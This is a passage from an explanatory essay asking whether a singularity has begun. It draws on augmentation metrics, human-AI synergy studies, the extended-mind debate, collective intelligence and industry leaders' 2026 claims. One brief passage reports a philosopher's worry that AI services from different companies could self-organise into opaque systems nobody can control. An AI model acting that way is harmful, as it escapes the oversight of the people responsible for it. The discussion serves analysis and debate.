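At the highest level of augmentation, there is therefore no person left to augment. The factor has the same problem. It is 9 if the person does a tenth of the work, 99 if they do a hundredth, and 999 if they do a thousandth. It grows without limit as the person's share shrinks and is undefined when the share reaches zero. Fulbright and Walters accept this, writing that augmentation will then be "a senseless quantity to measure".

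The factor can also rise without any improvement in the result. Suppose writing a report takes 100 units of work, and a person and a machine each do 50. If the machine takes over 49 of the person's units, the factor rises from 1 to 99, even if the report is only as good as before. Someone who judged progress towards a singularity by this ratio would consider people most augmented just before they stopped thinking about the task. The human contribution does not have this problem, because it falls to zero when the machine does equally well without the person.

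It is also unclear how to measure cognitive work. Fulbright had defined it by changes in the structure of information, but he came to regard such measures as "useless in a practical sense". He proposed two measures that depend only on results. Cognitive accuracy is the tendency to produce the desired result, and cognitive precision is the tendency to produce nothing else.

To try them out, Fulbright gave 46 students ten minutes to stop the broken clay targets from skeet shooting from littering a field and damaging the grass. Most people suggest covering or cleaning the field. He chose changes to the target, such as making it biodegradable, as the desired type of answer. A third of the students received no hints, a third received five and the rest received ten, such as "use a disposable object".

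| Hints | Ideas of the desired type | Other ideas | Increase in accuracy | Increase in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 73% | – | – |
| Five | 40% | 60% | 48% | 18% |
| Ten | 47% | 53% | 74% | 27% |

The 74% increase in accuracy and the 27% increase in precision describe the same 20-point change. Every idea was either of the desired type or not, so when the desired type's share rose by 20 points, the share of other ideas fell by 20. Fulbright divides the change by 27 to get the first figure and by 73 to get the second. If the desired type had gone from 1% of ideas to 2%, accuracy would have doubled while precision increased by only 1%.

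The experiment is also weak evidence about machines. It was small, and Fulbright chose hints to steer students towards the answers he then counted as successes. No machine took part, as he confirms in *On the Augmentation of Cognitive Accuracy and Cognitive Precision in Human/Cog Ensembles* (2023). The students had a list of suggestions that could have come from a textbook. The result still shows that good hints can redirect people's thinking within ten minutes.

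In a second study, people tried to solve four puzzles. About 75% failed without help, 37% failed when given a rule for each puzzle and 25% failed when shown a completed example. The experimenters supplied these hints too. Fulbright then compares his results with a study in which a neural network recognised 95.0% of melanomas and a group of 58 dermatologists recognised 86.6%. He treats the difference as a potential increase in the doctors' cognitive accuracy and says they would have done better with the network. That is plausible, but the study he cites compared M with H and didn't measure P. The reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the pair would probably do worse than the network alone.

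In *Does Using ChatGPT Result in Human Cognitive Augmentation?*, Fulbright and Morrison (2024) repeated the skeet problem with a real machine. Thirteen students used ChatGPT and thirteen worked without the internet. In both groups, ideas about the field outnumbered ideas about the target by almost four to one. Some ChatGPT users also suggested teaching shooters about gun safety, which would not help the grass. Fulbright and Morrison considered this a case of negative augmentation.

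They also asked students whether an imaginary professor should retire at 67 or 70. Eight of the 15 who used ChatGPT gave an expert-quality justification (53%), compared with four of the ten who didn't (40%). With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance. Those without ChatGPT could use anything else on the internet, and all four of their good answers came from students who had found a retirement calculator, so ChatGPT was being compared with a tool designed for the job.

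These results are for a version of ChatGPT from the winter of 2023–24, so they are weak evidence about current systems. Fulbright and Morrison also report that they had to discard several tasks because ChatGPT immediately gave a perfect answer. The gain on those tasks might have been large, but the human contribution would have been zero at best.

### Ability alone and ability with AI

So far, H and P have been averages, which can't show whether the people who do best alone also do best with a machine. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) investigated this with data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions from a pool of 396 in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person first answered three questions alone, then nine with either GPT-4o or a weaker language model, Llama-3.1-8B.

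People happened to get questions of different difficulty, so their raw scores are not directly comparable. Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between a person's ability and the question's difficulty:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A person has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if their ability equals its difficulty, and a 73% chance if their ability is one unit higher. Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI, and let each question's difficulty differ between the two conditions.

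People's ability without AI and their ability with it had a correlation of 0.34. The correlation was 0.64 in a smaller group who had answered six questions alone instead of three. The second figure may be more accurate for individuals, since three questions are too few to measure a person's ability well. Even at 0.64, the person who does best without AI would often not be the one who does best with it. Greater ability without AI still helped people who had AI, but only about half as much as it helped people working alone.

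People alone averaged 55.5%, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. People gained an average of 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. Both models showed synergy, since people using either one did better than the person or the model alone. The 32-point gap between the models shrank to about six points when people used them, so people contributed about 26 points more with the weaker model.

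Copying the AI's answers can't explain all of this, because people also improved on questions the AI could not solve alone. Riedl and Weidmann found a different pattern in an older experiment, in which people saw an AI's fixed advice but could not discuss it. Those people did worse than they would have alone on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation might therefore help, though people converse with many generative systems and average synergy with these is still negative. GPT-4o and Llama also left plenty of room for improvement on these questions, while a model that scored 98% would leave hardly any.

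The people who did best with AI tended to write messages that took account of the information it had. In this study, theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know and intend, predicted how well people performed with AI but not how well they performed alone. However, Riedl and Weidmann used language models to judge theory of mind from people's messages, so they may partly have measured how well people write instructions.

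### From 0.64 to 6.3

On a bell curve, a gain of 0.64 standard deviations lifts an average person above about 74% of people who don't have the tool. The more recent figure of 0.53 lifts them above about 70%. The best of eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average, so a gain of 0.64 covers about a tenth of the distance from the average person to the best.

A tool could produce superhuman performance without making the average person superhuman. If it added 0.64 standard deviations to everyone's general ability, about 50 people could outperform the best unaided person in the world. The gain among the ablest people therefore matters more than the average gain, and the evidence on it is less encouraging. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, the ablest people gained least, though partly because they had less room to improve. In METR's first trial, AI slowed expert programmers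 down.

However, one can't convert an experiment's result directly into a position among all humans, because the standard deviation in *g* measures how much the participants' scores varied on the experiment's task. A gain of 14 percentage points is 0.7 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 20 points, but 1.4 if it is 10. The same tool would therefore seem twice as powerful in the group whose scores varied less. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that putting speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale does not make them equally valuable.

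Most tests are also too easy to measure superhuman ability. On a test where people average 55% with a standard deviation of 10 points, someone 6.3 standard deviations above the average would have to score 118%.

On a narrow task, by contrast, a tool can easily add more than 6.3 standard deviations. Suppose people multiply an average of ten pairs of four-digit numbers in ten minutes, with a standard deviation of three, and a calculator lets them do 60. The gain is almost 17 standard deviations, but nobody would call a person with a calculator superintelligent.

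### What a general test would need

A general test would have to cover many kinds of task, and a tool that helped with all of them would deserve more credit than its average gain suggests. If k tests have an average correlation of r with one another, a gain of *g* on each raises the total score by

k*g* / √(k + k(k − 1)r) standard deviations.

If ten tests correlate with each other at 0.3, which is typical of the weaker links between cognitive tests, a gain of 0.64 standard deviations on each test becomes a gain of 1.05 on the total. The gain is larger on the total because few people are good at everything, so someone who is fairly good at all ten tests ranks higher overall than on any single test. To raise an average person's total to that of the best of eight billion people, the tool would have to add almost four standard deviations on every test.

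The test would also need questions that very few unaided people can answer, and enough exceptional people to try them. Testing a few hundred volunteers and extrapolating from a bell curve would be unreliable, because nobody knows whether abilities follow the curve at the extremes. Everyone would have to be given the same amount of time, and the unaided scores would have to come from a fixed date.

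Separating the person's contribution from the machine's may be the hardest part. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, start from someone who pastes each question into the AI and submits its reply. They call the success rate of the best such low-effort strategy the AI floor, c. If F is the chance that a person can do the human part of the task, and everyone else falls back on this strategy, then

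chance of passing = c + (1 − c)F.

With a floor of 50%, someone with an F of 20% passes 60% of the time and someone with an F of 80% passes 90% of the time, so a 60-point difference in skill produces only a 30-point difference in results. As the machine improves and the floor rises, it becomes harder to detect what the person adds. To measure people as precisely as before, the test needs (1 + c)/(1 − c) times as many questions, which is three times as many for a floor of 50% and 19 times as many for a floor of 90%.

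Peh and colleagues recommend measuring the floor before anyone takes the test, by having the AI attempt each question repeatedly. Five failures in a row show only that the floor is probably below 45%, and 29 are needed to show that it is below 10%. The testers would have to repeat this whenever the model changed. Peh and colleagues also found, in about 700 simulated attempts, that many familiar ways of making a task hard no longer stop a current model. After people submit their work, the testers would switch the AI off and question them about the work to check that they understand it.

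Other researchers also want to test people and AI together. *UpBench* (2025) describes a proposal by Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve tasks together. *CentaurEval* (2025) applies a similar idea to programming, using tasks that the best AI can't complete alone and that would be inefficient for a person to do by hand.

Such tasks are good for comparing people's skill at working with AI, but they would exaggerate how much people contribute in general. If AI can do 90 of 100 ordinary tasks alone and a test uses only the other ten, people may seem indispensable even though they are needed for only a tenth of the work. A test of whether human-machine pairs are superhuman would have to include the other 90 and let the machine try them without human help.

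## Whether networked tools already count as partial augmentation

A general test of human-machine pairs would be hard to build, but Vinge thought it was clear without one that augmentation had begun. He wrote in 1993 that whenever people get better at finding and sharing information, "in some sense we have achieved an increase over natural intelligence", and that most of the engineers responsible did not recognise their work as intelligence amplification. By his standard, networked tools (the internet, search engines, shared databases and AI assistants on ordinary screens and keyboards) augment almost everyone who uses them. This standard is very low, since a telephone directory or a faster postal service would also meet it.

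Vinge thought a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test, even without a network connection. He offered no test results. The person could have used a dictionary on disk for the vocabulary questions and a calculator for the arithmetic, but an ordinary workstation of 1993 would have been little help in choosing the next shape in a series of patterns. Even if Vinge was right, top marks show only that someone has reached the limit of what the test can measure, and a few people come close to that without a computer.

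Without its owner, the workstation would have scored about zero, so nearly all of the pair's score came from the human. One could describe the result as a more intelligent person or as an equally intelligent person with a good source of information. The choice depends partly on where a mind ends.

### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that a mind can include things outside the skull. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players must decide whether a falling shape will fit into a gap. Rotating the shape 90 degrees mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including 200 to select the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape fits.

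If a player had a brain implant that turned the image as fast as the button does, most people would say the implant did some of the player's thinking. The button does the same job. Clark and Chalmers generalise this into what Clark later called the parity principle: if something in the world does what we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking.

They then make a stronger claim, about belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. One can set out the argument in four steps:

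1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was in her memory, ready to guide her actions.
2. The address in Otto's notebook is ready to guide his actions in the same way.
3. Information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, and being outside the head does not prevent it from playing that role.
4. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and part of his mind is on paper.

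Many critics look for a difference between Otto and Inga. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but Inga could also lose access to her memory for an evening by drinking too much. Another difference is that Otto has to read the address, whereas Inga simply recalls it. Clark and Chalmers reply that the Terminator, the film robot, sees his memories as text in front of his eyes, and they are still memories.

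In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark says the most common objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and learns where the museum is when he reads it. Clark replies that one could say the same of Inga, who would first believe that her memory held the address and then consult it. Nobody describes her like that, because she uses her memory without thinking about it, and Otto uses his notebook in the same way. This is a good answer for a notebook that someone has opened several times a day for years, but it is less convincing for a tool that its owner still thinks about while using it.

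Clark and Chalmers accept that not everything a person consults is part of their mind. They name four features of Otto's case:

- Otto rarely acts on a matter that the notebook covers without consulting it.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed it at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers consider the first three conditions crucial but are unsure whether past endorsement is required, because people may also acquire beliefs without noticing. A book in Clark's home library fails these conditions, and other people usually do too. Chalmers later stipulates that someone who relies on extended-mind technology can count as an AI. This stipulation depends on some such list of conditions, since otherwise anyone who owns books might qualify.

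### Search engines and AI assistants

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet was likely to fail several of their criteria, except for someone "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting". Reliance and skill are no longer unusual, since many people carry a phone everywhere and reach for it whenever they don't know something. The remaining condition is trust, and in *Memento's Revenge* Clark judged that mobile access to Google still failed because people do not automatically endorse what they find.

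| Condition | Otto's notebook | Contact list on a phone | Search engine | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner routinely consults it | Yes | Yes | Often | Depends on the person |
| Access is easy | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a connection | Yes, with a connection |
| The owner automatically endorses the answer | Yes | Yes | For simple facts | Some people do |
| The owner endorsed the information earlier | Yes | Usually | No | Usually not |

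Of the three modern tools, the contact list meets the criteria best. People enter most of the numbers themselves, dial them without checking and no longer memorize them. But it also adds the least to anyone's intelligence. A search engine is far more useful because it contains things its users have never known, but they also have the most reason to check those things.

AI assistants have revived the dispute. *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems* (2026) argues that generative AI meets the conditions for a joint cognitive system more fully than earlier tools did. These conditions include reliable access, adaptation by both sides, and using AI output without fully verifying it independently. The last condition is weaker than automatic endorsement, as it would cover a manager who relies on an assistant's summary after checking a couple of the figures.

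*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". Language models tend to state high confidence whether or not they are right, so a sensible user checks their output. Clark's condition requires automatic endorsement, which a user who checks does not give.

Together, these points imply that someone who believes everything an assistant produces has a better claim to an extended mind than someone who checks the same assistant's output, even though the person who checks gets better answers. Anyone who wants "extended mind" to mean an improved mind will have to change the conditions for having one. Margondai and colleagues prefer José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's notion of an "AI extender", which does not require automatic endorsement.

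Clark has moved in a similar direction. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) argues that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems out of brains and outside resources, so using generative AI continues a very old habit. Clark gives the example of human Go players, who began to make more original moves after superhuman programs appeared. But he also wants people to learn what to trust and when. That is sound advice, and it fits biological memory better than the original condition did, since most people trust their memory of their own address without hesitation but would double-check their memory of a phone number they heard once.

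The endorsement condition is also a condition for belief, and an AI assistant seems a poor candidate for storing beliefs. Otto's address was in the notebook before he needed it, but an assistant usually composes its answer only when someone asks, so it would be odd to say that the person already believed it. The Tetris button is a closer comparison, because the assistant does part of the work of reaching an answer. Under the parity principle, we should then ask whether we would count the same process as part of the person's thinking if it happened in their head. A brain module that produced finished essays on request, by steps the person couldn't follow, might seem separate from their own mind. But people can't follow the steps by which their brains find words either.

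Whether a tool counts as partial augmentation also depends on control. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) considered whether a language model could itself have an extended mind. They built Digital Andy, which answers questions about Clark's philosophy. For each question, a separate program searches 58 of Clark's publications, almost a million words, and gives the most relevant passages to a GPT model along with the question.

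Smart and colleagues noticed two differences from Otto. First, the model already contained some information about Clark's work, whereas Otto presumably doesn't have the address in his head. They did not think this mattered much, provided the model used the passages. Someone who can work out 777 × 999 mentally might still use a pencil, and it would play the same part in the calculation as it does for someone who needs it. Second, Otto decides to open his notebook, while the model received whatever the program selected. They concluded that Digital Andy did not qualify as an extended system.

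Someone who types a question into a search engine is like Otto, while someone whose assistant reads their messages, decides what they need to know and drafts the reply is more like Digital Andy. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) nonetheless argues that such ambient systems can become part of their users' minds if they do the same job as the mental function they replace, adapt to the user as the user adapts to them, and are causally coupled to the user. It challenges opponents who accept that mental states are defined by the role they play to specify what such a system would still lack. One possible answer is that the user does not decide when to consult it.

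### The pencil and the mathematician

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, think the whole approach rests on a mistake they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is concluding that an object is part of a thinker because it interacts closely with the thinker. They open with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 "because it was coupled to the mathematician." Similarly, the neurons that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle but are not part of it.

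They argue that whether an object is part of a mind depends on what goes on inside it. They propose that cognition involves particular kinds of causal process, and states whose meaning does not come from convention. The words in Otto's notebook mean something only because English speakers use them in a certain way, whereas the states of Inga's brain have meaning without any such agreement. Human memory also follows laws that don't apply to a notebook. For example, people remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

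Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that much of the dispute was a failure of communication. The joke about the pencil proves less than it seems to, because no single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either. The claim was always that the pencil is part of a larger system that does the thinking.

On meaning, Clark asks us to imagine Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words, which they read when necessary. The words would have conventional meanings, but we would surely count the store as part of the Martians' memory. On causal laws, he argues that the processes inside the head may be as varied as those outside it. Adams and Aizawa answer that he has not produced any interesting law that covers both brains and tools. They seem right that a psychologist who studies forgetting would learn little from Otto's notebook, which is a good reason to study notebooks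 separately but doesn't settle whether Otto had a belief.

The accusation of a fallacy also misses the central argument. Clark and Chalmers infer that the notebook is part of Otto's mind from the role its contents play, not merely from the fact that he always has it with him, so the dispute is about whether playing that role is enough. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher likewise deny that the main argument commits the fallacy, and they add a requirement that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what its activity means. A lawyer who files a document written by an AI might meet this requirement by standing by every line, but would not if they blamed the software for the mistakes.

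Language models have weakened some of the evidence that the mind is confined to the brain. Adams and Aizawa observed that brains could process language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while ordinary electronic devices could not. Machines can now do all three. Adams and Aizawa could still say that machines do these things differently from brains, but their test of meaning has also become harder to apply. They argue that brain states can't get their meanings by agreement because nobody can identify a particular state and assign it a meaning. Much the same is true of the numerical values inside a language model, which training sets without anyone choosing what each stands for.

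None of this would make the model part of its user. A machine that meets every requirement for thinking may simply be a second thinker, and two people in conversation do not normally become one mind. Clark and Chalmers allow exceptions for unusually interdependent couples, such as the basketball coach John Wooden and his wife, who remembered people's names for him.

Researchers can measure how much a tool augments people without deciding where the mind ends, because the gain is the same wherever that is. Someone who agrees with Adams and Aizawa can still accept that a search engine helps people answer far more questions, but will say that it makes them better informed rather than more intelligent.

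### Remembering where to look

If a search engine took over some remembering, people might store less in their heads. In *Google effects on memory*, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) reported this in a much-cited set of four experiments. When people expected to have access to information later, they remembered less of the information itself and more about where to find it. Difficult questions also seemed to make people think of computers. Sparrow and colleagues concluded that the internet had become a primary form of transactive memory, in which members of a group rely on one another to remember things.

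Two replication attempts have found no clear support for the claim about difficult questions. The original evidence came from a version of the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of a printed word and are slower if its meaning distracts them. After hard trivia questions, computer-related words appeared to slow people down. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed replication by Colin Camerer and colleagues in 2018. The p-value was 0.26 for the first round of data and 0.45 for both rounds together, so chance alone could easily have produced a difference of that size. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* describes a later attempt that stayed closer to the original design and found no clear effect.

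These failures do not directly concern the finding that people remember less of what they expect to look up. Margondai and colleagues write that components of that result have repeatedly failed to replicate, so they cite the 2011 paper as history rather than evidence. This may be too harsh on the memory finding. James Schooler and Benjamin Storm (2021) found that people remembered saved information less well than deleted information, provided they had reason to think the computer saved it reliably. That fits Clark's account well, since people seem to rely on an external store instead of their memory only when they trust that store.

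Other experiments support the same conclusion. KQED's *Recent studies on the Google effect add to evidence that the internet is making us dumber* describes a 2021 study that compared people who searched for information online with people who received it on a screen. The searchers learned less, although they found what they were looking for. In *Digital amnesia* (2026), people who took screenshots of works of art later remembered them considerably less well than people who only looked at them.

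KQED's headline goes beyond this evidence. It may be sensible to remember less of what one can look up in seconds, and a poorer memory for trivia is hardly a general loss of intelligence. Evidence about the long-term effects of technology is mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. They also cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. But healthier people may be more likely to use technology, so this doesn't show that technology protected them.

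The pattern Sparrow and colleagues reported is awkward for the view that the web is part of our beliefs. People who remember where to find a fact, but not the fact itself, are in the same position that critics ascribe to Otto. They believe that the answer is in a certain place, and they learn the answer when they look. "Transactive memory" seems a better description of using search engines, with the internet as something like a well-informed colleague.

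### From people to groups

In Vinge's internet scenario, a large network and its users become superhuman together. Of the projects he listed in 1993 for amplifying intelligence, he thought the internet was progressing fastest and that people vastly underestimated it. He also suggested designing software for small teams as though each team were a "combination organism", with tools that kept attention on the problem rather than the members' egos.

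By 2010, Vinge was saying that "humans plus the cloud" was already evidence of radical intellectual change in human culture. But he saw that the two sides could not grow equally, because there are only a few billion people, while the machines have much more room to improve. If three quarters of the world's population were already online, connecting everyone else would add at most a third more minds. Any large increase after that would have to come from better ways of organising people or from the machines. If it came mostly from the machines, the scenario would gradually turn into the one in which AI becomes superhuman, even though people would still be online.

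The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) defends a version of the scenario, arguing that many people are becoming nodes in a global brain network. She worries that AI services from different companies might self-organise into larger, opaque systems that no one knows how to control. Such systems could be dangerous without humanlike intelligence, just as thousands of trades can cause a financial crash that no one planned.

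Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they do much worse than one person at many other tasks. For example, Bostrom wrote, "you can't have a real-time conversation with 'the scientific community'".

In his 2014 book, Bostrom used the term collective superintelligence for a system made up of many smaller intellects. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, adding more intellects or organising them better can improve such a system, which is especially good at work that divides into parts. According to AISafety.info, Bostrom reserves the term for hypothetical systems far more powerful than present human groups. A company can design every component of a smartphone, but no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute. The site also suggests that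 ten thousand average physicists would not have discovered general relativity.

Whether that last example is right depends on each average physicist's chance of making the discovery independently, which nobody knows. If it were one in a million, ten thousand physicists would have a 1% chance between them, and a million would have a 63% chance. If the discovery was beyond all of them, adding more would achieve nothing. Large networks therefore help most when somebody in them already has the answer, or nearly has it, and the hard part is finding that person.

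Networks can also combine many slightly reliable opinions, which the internet makes much easier to collect. Suppose that each person is right about a yes-or-no question 51% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of 1,001 people is then right about 74% of the time, and a vote of 10,001 people almost 98% of the time. But the internet also makes it much harder to keep opinions independent, and the gain disappears if everyone copies the same web page, because they then make the same mistakes and the vote is no more accurate than the page.

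Psychologists have tried to measure the intelligence of small groups directly. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks that included brainstorming, visual puzzles and negotiation. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the first of their two studies, about the same share as *g* usually does in individuals. A group's score on this factor was only weakly related to its members' average intelligence or to the intelligence of its cleverest member. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and if they shared the talking more evenly.

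Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017), however, reanalysed data from several such studies and found little support for a general factor. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people. Members' own IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and turn-taking had no effect. In reply, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies with 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and reported that how well a group worked together predicted it better than its members' individual skill did.

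The larger dataset makes it more likely that some general factor of collective intelligence exists, although researchers still dispute how much individual intelligence matters. That dispute is less important for the singularity, because the factor only compares groups with other groups. A team could have the highest collective intelligence in the world and still do worse than its own best member at most tasks. Showing that a networked group is superhuman would require comparing it with the best individuals across many kinds of work, which is much the same test that human-machine pairs need.

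### Did the singularity begin with writing?

Networked tools therefore augment people in Vinge's modest sense, and perhaps groups as well. But if a search engine counts as augmentation, so does writing, which has arguably done more for human thought. It lets people keep accounts, check a proof line by line and learn from earlier generations. Clark and Chalmers suggest that language itself may explain as much of humanity's recent intellectual explosion as changes in the brain do. A sceptic can conclude that the singularity began thousands of years ago, in which case the word describes nothing new.

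This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks that any increase over natural intelligence is enough for a singularity. Vinge did not think so, since he counted better access to information as augmentation in the same essay that put the singularity in the future. Augmentation comes in degrees, but a singularity requires that intelligence either cross some threshold or begin to contribute to its own growth.

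Vinge's threshold for the singularity was that the leading minds would be beyond our understanding. In 2010 he used it to distinguish the singularity from agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, and writing does not meet it either. The first scribes could do things their neighbours could not, but a neighbour's child could learn to read in a few years and then follow what the scribes had written. A dog cannot learn to follow the scribe or the child, and Vinge accordingly took the rise of humans among the animals as the most recent comparable event. If language set humans apart, a sceptic who traces the singularity back to the first speakers is partly right, because their arrival may well have been one from the point of view of the other animals.

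It is harder to argue that writing lacks this feedback loop. Literate people used written records to invent better mathematics, printing and eventually computers, all of which helped the next inventors. Suppose, for illustration, that each round made people 50% more capable and took 300 years. Over 5,000 years there would be almost 17 rounds, and capability would rise about 860-fold. If a round took three months, about as long as training a leading AI model, the same increase would take a little over four years. Someone who defines the singularity as accelerating change, or as technology that improves technology, can say that it used to be slow, but has no clear reason to say that it did not start with writing.

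A better answer, from those who require an intelligence explosion, is that writing mostly increased what people knew and could keep track of, while the brains that did the inventing stayed roughly the same. Each generation also had to spend years learning to read from scratch. Every step of improvement depended on human minds, so the loop could go no faster than people could learn and think. Search engines and shared databases have shortened some of those steps, but each still needs a person. An AI assistant that can do part of the work of designing its successor is different, because that part no longer has to wait for a human mind.

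## What each definition says about the world at the end of 2026

### Who says that it has begun

AI systems now do part of the work of designing their successors, and some of the people who run AI companies have concluded that the singularity is already here. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He argued that AI was already helping with AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". That satisfies a definition on which each improvement in technology speeds up the next, but such a definition doesn't require anything superhuman. He can't have meant that the future was now impossible to foresee, because the same essay predicts machines with novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots doing practical jobs in 2027. Altman also expected people to merge with machines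 slowly, so he doesn't really choose between the machine route and the human one.

In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity", which ABC News took to mean that AI could improve itself. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *马斯克和奥尔特曼达成共识：人类已迈入AI奇点时代* (2026), reports another remark from the same podcast, that AI could already automate 30 to 40% of the work people do. If that is right, AI still falls well short of Bostrom's superintelligence, which has to beat the best people in practically every field. Altman therefore has to define the singularity by self-improvement or rapid change.

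Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told a conference in May that we were in the "foothills of the singularity". Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, reports that by "singularity" he meant "the era that we're in". By that definition, the singularity has begun regardless of what machines can do. Axios adds in *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that Hassabis thought AGI could arrive within four years, so he did not think any machine had reached even the human level.

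Elon Musk wrote in July that AI had surpassed people in many ways and that we were in the singularity. Surpassing people in many ways is a low standard, which computers arguably met decades ago. By November he was making a much stronger claim. *Welcome to the Singularity*, a forum post by srmanuel (2026), quotes him as saying that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". It also quotes him welcoming people to the singularity because of a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in self-driving software, which would be a narrow achievement. *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that President Trump has ordered AI to be renamed "super intelligence" and that Musk will rename a company unit to match, but the new names don't make the machines more capable.

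The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote on 25 November that the past week was much as he had always imagined "the beginning of an AI singularity". He hoped it would be a singularity only for people who work on hard mathematical problems. Two days later, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concluded that we are not yet in a "post-human" singularity, because people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and make sense of the results. However, people would also set the agenda for an obedient superintelligence.

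### Six verdicts

These speakers mostly agree about what AI can do and disagree about how much of it a singularity requires.

| Condition | Verdict in early December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AGI | Probably met for the median person, but not for skilled professionals | The best public model matches a professional on about 41% of freelance projects |
| A machine better than the best people in practically every field | No | AI outdoes mathematicians on famous problems but falls below a good employee's standard in other research |
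| An intelligence explosion under way | Not established | AI leads a growing minority of AI research, and nobody has shown that this is what makes progress accelerate |
| Superhuman augmented people | Only as human-machine pairs, in a few fields | Pairs have proved what no unaided person had, but nobody has measured how much the person added |
| A superhuman network of people and machines | Arguably in mathematics, not in general | Recent proofs combine the work of many people and several AI systems |
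| Loss of predictability | Partly | Forecasters badly misjudged the timing, but people had foreseen the general direction |

### Paid work and hard diagnoses

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The agents do the projects themselves, so these scores measure machine ability, not human augmentation.

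Genewein and colleagues require an AGI to match the median human on most cognitive tasks, and the best models probably do. A company that replaced its freelancers with Fable 5.2 would still be disappointed more than half the time, but each project compares the model with someone who does that kind of work for a living. The median person is not a professional in most trades. Someone who was competent in one trade out of twenty, and took on projects from all of them, would score about 5%.

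Their ability to match people across the full range of tasks is more doubtful. Hassabis told Albergotti that an AGI will have to understand the physical world. On 25 November, according to VentureBeat, his colleague Shane Legg brought forward the AGI forecast he had held for almost two decades, so he presumably still expects AGI in the future. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had already said in March that AGI was here, according to IT之家. The definitions differ so much that all three could be describing the same machines accurately.

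Evidence from ordinary office work counts against a more general superiority. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own research and graded the results by hand. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the way to that standard and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and had trouble picking out the key findings.

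AI systems appear to do better in medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) compares a system called MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

| Cases | Machine alone | Physicians with reference materials |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard, from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergencies | 80% | 47% |

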